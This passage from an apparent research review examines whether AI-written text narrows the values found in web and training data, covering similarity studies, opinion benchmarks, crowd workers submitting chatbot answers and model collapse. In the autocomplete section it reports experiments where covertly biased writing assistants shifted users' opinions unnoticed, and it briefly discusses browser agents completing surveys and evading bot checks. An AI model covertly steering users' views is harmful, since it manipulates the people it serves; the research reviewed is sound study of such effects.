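In Dolezal and colleagues' Internet Archive samples, pairs of AI-written or AI-assisted sites had an average similarity of 0.0701, 33 percent higher than the 0.0526 for pairs of other sites. Both numbers are close to zero because two random web pages usually have little in common. The AI sites also had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest.

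Differences in subject could explain the gap in similarity between AI and human pages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two pages on the same subject have a similarity of 0.40 and two pages on different subjects have a similarity of 0.04. Human pages would average about 0.0526 if 3.5 percent of pairs shared a subject, and AI pages would average about 0.0701 if 8.4 percent did. This gap would arise without any change in the opinions the pages express. This is a realistic concern because AI text is more common on commercial pages, and Dolezal and colleagues do not describe any matching by topic.

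Subject matter could also explain much of the cheerfulness, since a shop praises its products whoever writes the page, but it may not explain all of it. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector based on ideas instead of wording, found that AI text tends to overstate claims and leave out drawbacks that human writers mention. One AI review described a laptop as ideally balanced and named no downsides. Leaving out a product's drawbacks is not in itself a narrowing of values, though.

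Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether pages became more alike as AI text became more common. Across about 34 monthly samples, the amount of AI text correlated with average similarity at 0.47 and with positive sentiment at 0.56. These correlations are weak evidence that AI text caused the changes. The amount of AI text rose through most of the period, so anything else that rose would correlate with it, including a growing share of shops among the pages the Archive saved. Neighboring months also tend to resemble each other, so 34 months provide less information than 34 independent observations. A better test would remove the overall trend and check whether similarity jumped in the months when AI text did.

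The effect on the web as a whole would also be smaller than 33 percent. If 35 percent of pages contain AI text, only about 12 percent of random pairs consist of two AI pages. If an AI page and a human page are no more alike than two human pages, average similarity would rise by about 4 percent, from 0.0526 to about 0.0547.

The correlation for style was 0.24 and not statistically significant, although 83 percent of the Americans surveyed leaned toward believing that distinct writing styles are disappearing. With so few months, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.5, so they do not rule out an effect on style. The measure was also crude, since it counted shared three-character strings in the first 2,000 characters of each page.

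Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the online "Overton window", the range of opinions that people consider acceptable, may be narrowing. Their measurements do not test this, because two pages that disagree about abortion will usually have more similar embeddings than a page about abortion and one about dog grooming.

### Similar answers from different models

Comparing answers to the same request controls for subject matter. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

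Schaeffer and colleagues object that these numbers lack a suitable comparison. The original study compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, but answers expressing different ideas on the same subject score about 0.7. The original study's pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so part of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In a new test on 15 more recent models, about 80 percent of the metaphors for time involved a river.

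People also like rivers, but neither study measured how often they would choose one. Contamination is already making its own effects harder to study. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced human answers in a small pilot, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that models had written most of them.

Results for factual content are mixed. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often give only a small, familiar subset of the valid answers to a question. But *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that newer models generally produce more varied factual claims than older ones, though still less varied than web search results. Neither of these studies measured values, and the most common type of request in Jiang and colleagues' study was for creative writing.

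### Political opinions

Early research on models' opinions used surveys. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions from large opinion polls. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Overall, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

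The model also gave almost no weight to a common answer on some questions. It assigned a probability of 1.35 percent to the answer that a strong economy matters more than a good democracy, which 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it does not show the size of the gap on a typical question. The model is also three years old, and models' answers to multiple-choice questions often differ from what they write in essays.

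Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, therefore used realistic writing requests. They combined 212 political issues with 1,000 templates, such as a request for a blog post, and collected answers from eight models available in November 2024. When the request did not specify a side, each model took the same position at least half the time on 156 to 180 of the issues, measured on a five-point scale from entirely in favor to entirely against. GPT-4o mini, for instance, was consistent on 180 issues, but neutral on 69 of these. Nearly everyone would want a consistent answer on some of the others, such as domestic violence.

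In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to much newer models before Sweden's 2026 election. In July and August 2026, they asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, for speeches, opinion pieces and other texts on 107 policy propositions. When not told to take a side, OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral or balanced text on 77 propositions. Grok wrote mostly one-sided text in favor of 50.

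It is debatable whether balanced text is narrow. A page that explains both sides of an argument mentions more viewpoints than a typical opinion piece. But a collection of only such pages would contain no text arguing for either side, and a model trained on it might learn only summaries of each position.

None of the six models wrote mostly negative text on any of the propositions, even though the propositions differed politically. On a scale from −2 to 2, the models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. A person with firm views on gender recognition would probably not support both. The models' stances seem to depend heavily on how people phrase their requests, so the opinions in published AI text would depend partly on which propositions people ask about.

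Bruinsma and colleagues used another model to classify the texts and had not finished checking its classifications against human judgments. They also collected only one answer to each request, with the models' random variation set to the minimum. More importantly for value narrowing, neither they nor Röttger and colleagues gave the same writing tasks to people. Their results show what models write by default, but not whether people would have expressed a wider range of values.

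### Moral values

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that models draw on fewer values than people. The researchers collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 human judgments and the reasons for them. Ten models then judged reworded versions of the dilemmas as many times as people had. A classifier extracted the values mentioned in each explanation, and the researchers sorted these into 60 groups.

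The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values that models mentioned and 35.2 percent of those that people mentioned. Nine of the ten were the same in both lists, so models favored mostly the same values as people but relied on them much more. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

The researchers also calculated the entropy of the values within each dilemma. On their scale, entropy is 0 if every explanation appeals to the same value and 1 if all values appear equally often. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was wider for dilemmas that divided people.

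Entropy is probably a safer measure of the size of the difference than the top-ten figures. Those figures imply that less common values made up about 3.5 times as large a share of people's mentions as of models'. But in the researchers' list of values that people mentioned more than models did, the largest difference is 41 percent. Both can be true only if people mentioned far fewer values overall.

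Reddit users are not a representative sample of humanity. Their comments date from 2024, so some may have been written by AI, which would make the real gap larger than the measured one. The models included GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, and nobody has shown that the gap is the same in the models people use now.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, similarly found that morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied less between languages than readers' morals did. They translated summaries of 14 novels from different countries into 14 languages, collected 588 morals that readers drew from them, and asked models to write morals for the same summaries. For one story, "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages. The two models' morals were still closer to the average reader's than readers' morals were to one another.

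The models' morals also appealed to security and benevolence more often than people's did, relative to rarer values such as power and hedonism. But the values were classified by models, which may recognize a value more easily when the writer names it. GPT-4o classified 36 percent of human morals and 3 percent of model ones as expressing none of the scheme's ten values. Gemini's figures were 5 percent and 0.1 percent. Some of the apparent difference in values could therefore reflect how explicitly people and models state them.

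Readers preferred the models' morals to those written by people, including people from their own country. A publisher who chooses what readers like best could therefore publish a narrower range of values without intending to.

*Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) scored how unusual the claims in human and AI essays were. Human essays averaged 0.170 and AI essays 0.037, a difference of 2.24 standard deviations, while the structure of the arguments was about equally unusual in both. This fits the idea that AI text can match human arguments in form and still repeat the most familiar points. The result is only indirect evidence about values, since an unusual claim may reflect an uncommon fact or a mistake.

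### How post-training can reduce variety

A pretrained model imitates many writers, but most AI text on the web presumably comes from assistants, which have a more consistent character. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train assistants. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

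This can suppress a minority view even if nobody considers it bad. Suppose a pretrained model expresses one view in 70 percent of its answers and the opposite view in 30 percent, matching the population. The people who compare answers are divided in the same way, and each prefers the answer they agree with. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, the result is:

odds after training = odds before training × (odds that people prefer the majority view)^(1/β)

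Here β (beta) is the strength of a penalty that keeps the assistant close to the pretrained model. Both odds on the right are 70 to 30, or about 2.3. A weaker penalty leaves less of the minority view:

| Penalty (β) | Share of answers expressing the minority view |
|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 30% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 1% |

The loss occurs because the method combines everyone's preferences into a single score. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer and found that models that score answers this way matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. Developers may also deliberately train assistants to avoid taking sides. That would help explain why OpenAI's model wrote so much balanced text about Swedish politics.

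Evidence on how much RLHF contributes is limited. Durmus and colleagues cite earlier work showing that RLHF makes models concentrate their multiple-choice answers on fewer options. But when they varied the amount of RLHF, they saw no strong effect on which countries' opinions the model's answers resembled. RLHF could therefore make answers less varied without changing whose opinions they are closest to. Other causes are likely too, since *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that larger models produce less varied factual claims than smaller ones. A direct test for values would give the same model Russo and colleagues' dilemmas before and after post-training.

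### Whether prompts, publishers and rival models restore variety

A model's default answers matter less if people can easily get different ones. In Bruinsma and colleagues' study, the six models followed instructions to support a proposition 83 to 93 percent of the time and instructions to oppose it 97 to 99 percent of the time, so a user who wants a one-sided essay on Swedish migration policy can usually get one.

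Prompting a model to reproduce the variety of a whole population is harder. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to answer as a Russian would, the probability it assigned to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable rose from 0.8 to 73.9 percent. About 31 percent of Russians gave that answer. The prompt replaced one narrow answer with another that was closer to a stereotype. Wu and Piper also asked their models to respond as native speakers from each country, but the morals still varied too little.

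*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) distinguishes steerable pluralism, a model's ability to adopt a particular viewpoint on request, from distributional pluralism, its ability to give answers that match the spread of views in a population. Russo and colleagues made progress on distributional pluralism by giving models sets of values drawn at random from those that people had mentioned in similar dilemmas, which increased the diversity of values by 13 percent. If that figure applies to average entropy, the average would rise from 0.46 to 0.52, still below the human 0.57. The method also requires a record of what people value, which a contaminated collection may not provide.

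People who publish AI text usually choose what it is about and often what it argues. Someone who opposes rent control and asks a chatbot for an article against it has supplied the opinion. Stated opinions therefore probably narrow less on the web than in tests of models' default answers. But many publishers of commercial pages or how-to guides have no particular view, and they may accept whatever values the model's text expresses.

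Suppose 40 percent of people hold a minority view. Half of those who publish AI text ask for their own view, and the other half accept a default that expresses the minority view 10 percent of the time. The minority view then appears in 25 percent of AI text. If AI text makes up 24 percent of a collection, the view's overall share falls from 40 to about 36 percent. This is a rough estimate with invented numbers, but it suggests that a large bias in models could have a modest effect on a single collection. The estimate covers only positions. People who choose their own position may still use the model's reasons, and the studies of moral values and essays found the clearest differences in reasons.

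Rival models could also restore some variety if they disagreed with one another. Grok differed most from the other models in the Swedish study, especially on migration, crime and gender. It averaged −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other models averaged 0.83. Grok did not always take the same side on that proposition. Of its 77 texts, 12 were in favor, 37 were against and 25 were neutral. But Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, and the models' averages on a third legal gender covered a much narrower range than the positions of Sweden's political parties, which ran from −2 to 2.

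Russo and colleagues tested whether combining models brings their answers closer to human judgments. For the best single models, the share of answers calling someone's behavior acceptable differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points. For a panel of all the models, the average difference was 22 points, rising to about 30 on the dilemmas that most divided people. The panel weighted each model equally, but the web will contain more text from the models that people use most.

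Models might also add viewpoints that human web text lacks. People who are not confident writers can use a chatbot to express opinions they would otherwise keep to themselves, and translation can bring an argument to readers who could not read the original. Any such gain depends on people supplying their own opinions. By default, models seem to reproduce some of the web's imbalance. When Durmus and colleagues translated the survey questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, their model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. On topics specific to one country, *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that models' knowledge reflected English sources more than local-language ones.

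### The missing comparison

No published study appears to directly compare viewpoints in AI-written and human-written web pages on the same topics. *SlopShape* (2026), which comes close in design, analyzed 12,900 commercial posts, apparently in groups of one human post and five AI posts written for the same prompt. The human post had the most unusual combination of features in its group 86 percent of the time, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance. But these features describe a post's structure, such as whether the conclusion restates the main point, rather than its author's values.

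A study of viewpoints could collect recent pages on contested questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and match AI and human pages by language, length, date and type of site. People who did not know which pages were AI-written would then record each page's position and the values it appealed to. The analysis should also limit how much any one publisher contributes, or a single owner of thousands of pages could determine the result.

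Detector errors would make human and AI pages look more alike than they are. Suppose a view appears in 40 percent of human pages and 25 percent of AI pages, a gap of 15 points. With the open Pangram model's error rates and the 25 percent share of AI text used in the earlier filtering example, the measured gap would be about 11 points. A stronger detector would reduce this problem, but the researchers would also need matched pages from before late 2022. People's own views or writing may have moved toward what models write, and if so, comparing only recent pages would make AI text look less narrow than it is.

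## People whose writing and answers are shaped by models

A text with a human author can still reflect a model's values. Someone can submit model text as their own work, accept a model's suggestions while writing, or pick up a model's language or opinions and repeat them later when writing without using one.

Submitting model text is contamination under a human name. Picking up a model's opinions is human drift. Accepting suggestions can involve both, because the text is partly the model's and the writer's view may change too. Detectors can help with only some of these cases:

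| What the person does | Where a model's values could enter | Could a detector see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Submits model text | The text | Often, if the text is long enough, but not if the answer is a rating or a choice |
| Accepts suggestions while writing | The text, and perhaps the writer's opinion | Sometimes, but a flag does not show whose opinion the text expresses |
| Writes alone after using models | The writer's habits or beliefs | No, and a flag would be a false positive |

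### Paid workers who submit model text

Researchers and AI companies pay people on online platforms to answer surveys, rate examples and write text. Two of the best-known platforms are Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, which mainly serves academic researchers. Workers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so anyone who finishes faster with a chatbot can earn more.

The first warning came from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), a very small study of 46 summaries of medical papers submitted by MTurk workers. General-purpose detectors did poorly on this material, and GPTZero caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and on ChatGPT's answers to the same task. Depending on the threshold, it labeled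 33 to 46 percent of the new summaries as AI-written.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of 168 summaries were AI-written (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then divided 720 workers among nine conditions. With no restrictions, the estimate was 27.6 percent. Directly asking workers not to use a language model lowered it to 24.0 percent, and also showing the paper's abstract as an image to prevent copying lowered it to 15.9 percent. Workers' own accounts were unreliable. Of the 31 who finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using a model.

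These figures are three years old and come from summarizing medical papers, a task that suits chatbots unusually well and reveals little about what a worker values. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked about surveys, which are meant to collect the worker's own views. Of the roughly 800 Prolific users they questioned, 34 percent said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that fewer than 10 percent did so very frequently, and that the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

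When people know what they think and ask a model only to phrase it, their answers still express their own opinions, which is fairly reassuring. Those opinions are lost if they instead ask the model what people generally think about immigration and submit the reply, but a detector would flag both answers.

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* also compares people's answers from three studies done before ChatGPT with answers from language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. According to Zulkey, people used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A survey with many model-written answers would make people look less hostile to one another than they are. A collection without the hostile answers is a poor record of public opinion,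 even though few developers would want a chatbot to repeat them.

Men, Black participants, Republicans, college graduates and people new to Prolific were more likely to report using AI for their answers. Keeping those answers could replace these groups' views with a model's output, but discarding them would leave the groups underrepresented.

### Why estimates range from 1 to 84 percent

Self-reports depend on honesty and memory, and detectors make mistakes. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by looking at what workers had asked ChatGPT. They matched the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with the same people's Prolific records from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model then checked whether conversations held during a task had supplied any of the answers.

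ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0 percent, and the share did not detectably increase in more than three years. About 68 percent of the workers had used AI at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11 percent of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The rest saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them, so nobody had to admit to any particular one. Adding the statement about AI raised the average count by 0.14, which implies that about 14 percent had used it. Both figures are probably much too low. About 63 percent of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if they behaved like the 408 people whose histories the researchers had, at least 43 percent of all workers had used it on a study. Embarrassment does not seem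 to explain the gap, since the anonymous method gave almost the same answer as the direct question. Workers may forget a quick question to a chatbot, or not count it as help.

The 1 percent figure may be too low, because about three-quarters of the 408 workers also used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers did not have those histories. It could also be too high for workers in general, because people who use ChatGPT every week presumably rely on it more than the average worker.

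The platform matters more than any of this. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms in summer 2025. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or pasted an answer to every open-ended question.

| Study | Platform and date | Task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
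| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | Summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries | about 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | Opinion survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, summer 2025 | Opinion survey | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 2022–2026 | All kinds of study | 1% |

The samples in the drone survey were small, and 8 percent is only four of 50 people. The researchers flagged nobody in another Prolific group of 50, whom they had asked not to use AI. But 41 of 49 people on MTurk is far too many to be due to chance. About 40 percent of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

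The suspected AI answers also differed in content. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle personal data, requests for its deletion appeared in 11 percent of the suspected AI answers and 30 percent of the others. The suspected AI answers typically covered four themes, compared with one in the others, but they were more alike. In multiple-choice questions, suspected AI users were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules on data.

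Xu and Malkin's data can't show that the models had weaker views on privacy. Their percentages imply that 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from MTurk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so comparing the two groups mostly compares the platforms. The flagged group also did worse on a reading question that chatbots answer easily, which suggests that many of them clicked through the multiple-choice questions at random.

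AI answers distort a collection more when they are more common and differ more from human ones. In the earlier example, 40 percent of people hold a view and 25 percent of AI texts express it. If AI supplies 1 percent of the answers, the view's measured share stays close to 40 percent, but if AI supplies 84 percent, the share falls to about 27 percent. Even a small proportion of AI answers can still matter when models nearly all give the same answer. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI use in 4.4 percent of responses inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points, which would require the AI answers to differ from the human ones by about 52 points.

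### Bots that complete whole surveys

In 2025, political scientist Sean Westwood showed that it was technically possible for an AI agent controlling a web browser to fill in a survey with no person involved, and described this as a potential existential threat to online surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others had overstated their case and conflated distinct risks. One member of the Rothschild group works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

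Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. Prolific's own checking tool flagged fewer than 1 percent as probably not human. It flagged around 16 percent of 400 MTurk responses, but their quality was so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

In a test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and none of the 124 completed by people. With so few human surveys, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4 percent, so the few responses flagged outside MTurk might all be mistakes. The test also did not measure how well the tool catches agents built to evade it. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outside researchers examine the tool.

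For now, people who consult chatbots seem to be a more common problem than agents working alone. When Xu and Malkin tested several browser agents on their own survey, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer questions meant for people.

### A study that tried to keep models out

Wu and Piper collected the lessons that readers in 14 language groups drew from stories. They wanted to compare these with models' answers, so they needed answers that were certainly human. They asked participants on Prolific not to use AI and said they would compare each answer with AI outputs. Every answer was a single sentence, far too short for the detectors described earlier.

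The researchers instead measured how similar each human answer was to models' answers for the same story, and inspected the most similar ones by hand. They discarded about 12 percent and collected replacements. One discarded answer was "Letting go of the one you love can be the greatest act of love." GPT-4o's answer had ended with nearly the same words, so the suspicion was reasonable. Another was "Violence and revenge can lead to everyone's downfall." GPT-4o had written that self-destructive conflicts and wars can bring down a civilization, but plenty of readers could have reached that conclusion by themselves.

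The filter discarded about 71 of the 588 answers (12 percent), but it is unclear how many of those were AI-written. If workers used AI as rarely as in Sehgal and colleagues' data, only about six of the 588 answers would have been AI-written, and more than nine in ten of the discarded answers would have been human. At Xu and Malkin's rate of 8 percent, at least a third of the discarded answers would have been human. If 30 percent of workers had used AI, as on the summaries in 2023, the filter would have missed at least 105 AI-written answers. None of these rates comes from the same task or mix of countries, so they only show how wide the range of possibilities is.

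Wu and Piper warn that their filter could favor human answers that are unlike a model's, which would exaggerate the difference between people and models that the study measures. When they repeated the similarity comparisons with the discarded answers included, the direction and statistical significance of the results did not change. They do not report a similar check for their counts of moral values.

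The same filter could do more damage if a developer used it to build an anchor. Models tend to give common human answers, so a filter that rejects answers resembling a model's will also reject many of the most common human ones. If most readers think a story is about the harm jealousy causes, the collection could end up with few answers about jealousy and too many unusual ones. The filter would also hide human drift. If some people had come to think more like models, it would discard their answers, and the collection would seem to show no change.

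Wu and Piper took great care to keep the human answers free of AI, but then used GPT-4o to correct the grammar. They told it to make only the smallest necessary changes, so it probably had little effect on the values expressed.

### Accepting a model's suggestions

Assistants that complete sentences raise a different problem, because the writer reads each suggestion and decides whether to use it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. In the other two groups, an assistant based on GPT-3 suggested more text whenever the writer paused for three-quarters of a second, and the writer could accept it one word at a time.

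The researchers used hidden instructions to make the assistant favor one side. They put one at the start of the text, but the model still followed writers who argued strongly for the opposite view. So the researchers added another just before the writer's latest sentence, telling the model to keep explaining why social media was good or bad, depending on the side. Five hundred other people then judged the opinions in the finished texts.

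According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people who used an AI assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterward that they held the same opinion. The doubling could be a rise from 10 to 20 percent or from 40 to 80 percent, so it does not show how many people changed their position.

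Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a subject on which few people have entrenched views. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to subjects on which views are more entrenched, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. The issues included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardized testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

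Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, both in their writing and in a survey afterward, and most did not realize that the suggestions were biased. The researchers later published the work in *Science Advances* as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them afterward, did not reduce the effect.

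Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people being more likely to adopt a view they write out themselves. If so, writing with an assistant may sway someone's opinions more than reading an AI-written web page.

These experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing task. They are good evidence that a biased assistant can change what people say they believe, but not that the change lasts. The change would affect later training data only if people still held the new opinion when they next wrote about the subject, perhaps months afterward.

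Assistants can change people's opinions without narrowing the range of opinions. If 100 people are split evenly on a question and all use an assistant that persuades one in five of those who disagree with it, the split becomes 60 to 40. If half of each side instead uses an assistant that favors one position, and the rest use an equally persuasive one that favors the other, the same number of people change their minds but the split stays at 50 to 50. Jakesch and colleagues' design resembled the second case, with one assistant on each side. Whether real assistants narrow opinion depends on how similar their biases are and how many people use each one. The assistants in the experiments also favored their positions much more strongly than an ordinary autocomplete feature would.

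In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with the base version of GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those written alone, but essays written with the base model were not, which suggests that post-training is part of the cause. Most of the loss of variety came from the text that InstructGPT supplied, and the parts people wrote themselves remained as varied as before. This looks more like model text contaminating the essays than a change in how people write.

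Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures. The Indian participants' writing moved toward Western styles and lost some cultural detail when they had AI suggestions. The experiment did not measure moral or political positions, though how someone describes a festival or a favorite food can reflect what they value.

A detector can sometimes identify text written with a model's suggestions, as the open Pangram model usually did in the test of co-written texts described earlier. But a flag would not show whether the writer had accepted the model's opinion or only its phrasing. A detector would also miss someone who found a suggestion convincing and then made the argument in their own words.

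### Borrowed words and changed beliefs

Speech is useful for studying whether models change people's own language, because a person talking without a script cannot paste in a chatbot's answer. Yakura and colleagues found that people now say words that language models favor, such as "delve", more often, and Xu and Malkin note that this could make AI text harder to detect. However, some speakers read from scripts, and a lecturer can read out a talk that ChatGPT drafted without changing how they normally speak, so unrehearsed conversation is better evidence.

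Even if people have learned words such as "delve" from chatbots, they can use them without changing their views. The reasons people give are more likely to reveal their values. Russo and colleagues found that models relied on autonomy much more heavily than people did when judging personal dilemmas. If people were adopting models' values, they should mention autonomy more often when they explain a moral judgment aloud or under supervision, and the increase should be larger among heavy chatbot users. A rise across the whole population would be weaker evidence, because moral attitudes also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

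The best experimental evidence that an AI system's influence can carry over into people's own judgments comes from tasks without moral content. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, first alone and then alongside a biased AI system. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the system disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. The researchers report that working with the system increased people's own bias.

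*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a stricter test. Participants classified tissue images in a mock medical task with advice from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors, and then did the same task alone. They continued to make the AI's mistakes.

These findings suggest that moral opinions shaped by a model could also persist after someone stops using it, but there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Participants had no previous opinion about an invented tissue sample, whereas most adults have thought about the death penalty and know people who will argue with them about it. A direct test would randomly assign people to have a chatbot for several months or to have none, and ask both groups to write about contested questions without help before that period and long after it.

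### Whether newly made training data is safer

Dolezal and colleagues warn about AI text in future pretraining data, but they expect post-training to be mostly unaffected. They reason that developers mostly create post-training data specifically for that purpose, or generate it in environments such as coding tasks where a program can check the result, rather than taking it from the open web.

A test of whether code runs does not depend on who wrote the pages in a web crawl, but such tests cannot decide disputed moral questions. For those, developers need people to write example answers or choose between two answers, and if those people use models to do this work, the data is not fully human. Developers also deliberately create much post-training data with models, so newly made data does not necessarily come from people.

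AI developers collect human judgments on platforms such as Prolific. In Sehgal and colleagues' Prolific data, 55 percent of AI-assisted submissions contained AI-supplied content for a subjective question, such as one about attitudes or preferences, and about 53 percent involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Workers who choose the better of two chatbot answers give a subjective opinion by clicking a button. This leaves no text for a detector to examine, and Prolific's optional detector for AI-assisted answers covers only open-ended questions.

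Workers also risked little by using AI. Researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for the rest. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 paid submissions for studies that had explicitly prohibited AI. They knew about the bans because they appeared in the workers' conversations with ChatGPT.

The strongest evidence for Dolezal and colleagues' view is that assisted submissions were still only 1 percent of the total. In a collection of 150,000 pairs of answers, like the one described at the start, that would be 1,500 pairs, too few to change the overall balance much unless they all leaned the same way. But the rate could be higher for training data. Assistance was more common on tasks that took longer and paid more, and writing a careful example answer probably does both. The 2023 summaries, which also required polished text, had a far higher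 estimated rate.

Suppliers could use other checks in addition to detectors. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, asking people whether they used AI, and adding open-ended questions that chatbots tend to answer differently from people. For example, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users wanted to have dinner with a scientist, compared with one of the 153 other participants. Sehgal and colleagues suggest combining warning signs about each worker across many studies. Removing the 5 percent of workers with the most AI-assisted submissions would have reduced AI use from 1.0 to 0.4 percent, if the platform could have identified them in advance.

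Preventing AI use can also make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, 29 percent of participants gave low-quality responses, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers asked directly not to use AI left out more of the essential information. They also point out that blocking copy and paste removes one of the best clues that someone has used a chatbot.

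This evidence comes from general research platforms. Companies that specialize in AI training data may select and supervise their workers more closely, but to check this, a developer would need to see their error rates, their rules on AI use and what happens to workers who break them. Watching every worker type would confirm who wrote an answer, but it would not show whether the workers' judgments had moved toward those of models. To find that out, a supplier would have to ask the same people the same contested questions every year and compare heavy chatbot users with other workers.

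## How a partly model-written anchor behaves over repeated training

Training one model on a human-data anchor that contains some AI text may do little harm. The larger concern is many rounds of training in which each model's output enters the next data collection.

Mathematical research on model collapse gives partial answers. Some results make collapse look inevitable and others make it look easy to avoid, mostly because they make different assumptions about the data and define collapse differently.

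### Discarding old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues proved their main results for replacement, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Their simplest case works like the earlier example of a view expressed in 1 of every 100 texts. Items keep disappearing until only one is left, and an item that made up 10 percent of the original text has a 10 percent chance of being the one that remains.

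They proved a similar result for a bell curve, whose width shrinks to zero while its average drifts ever further from its starting value. Both results assume that the developer discards the original data and the previous round's data. The first published version misstated this assumption, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it.

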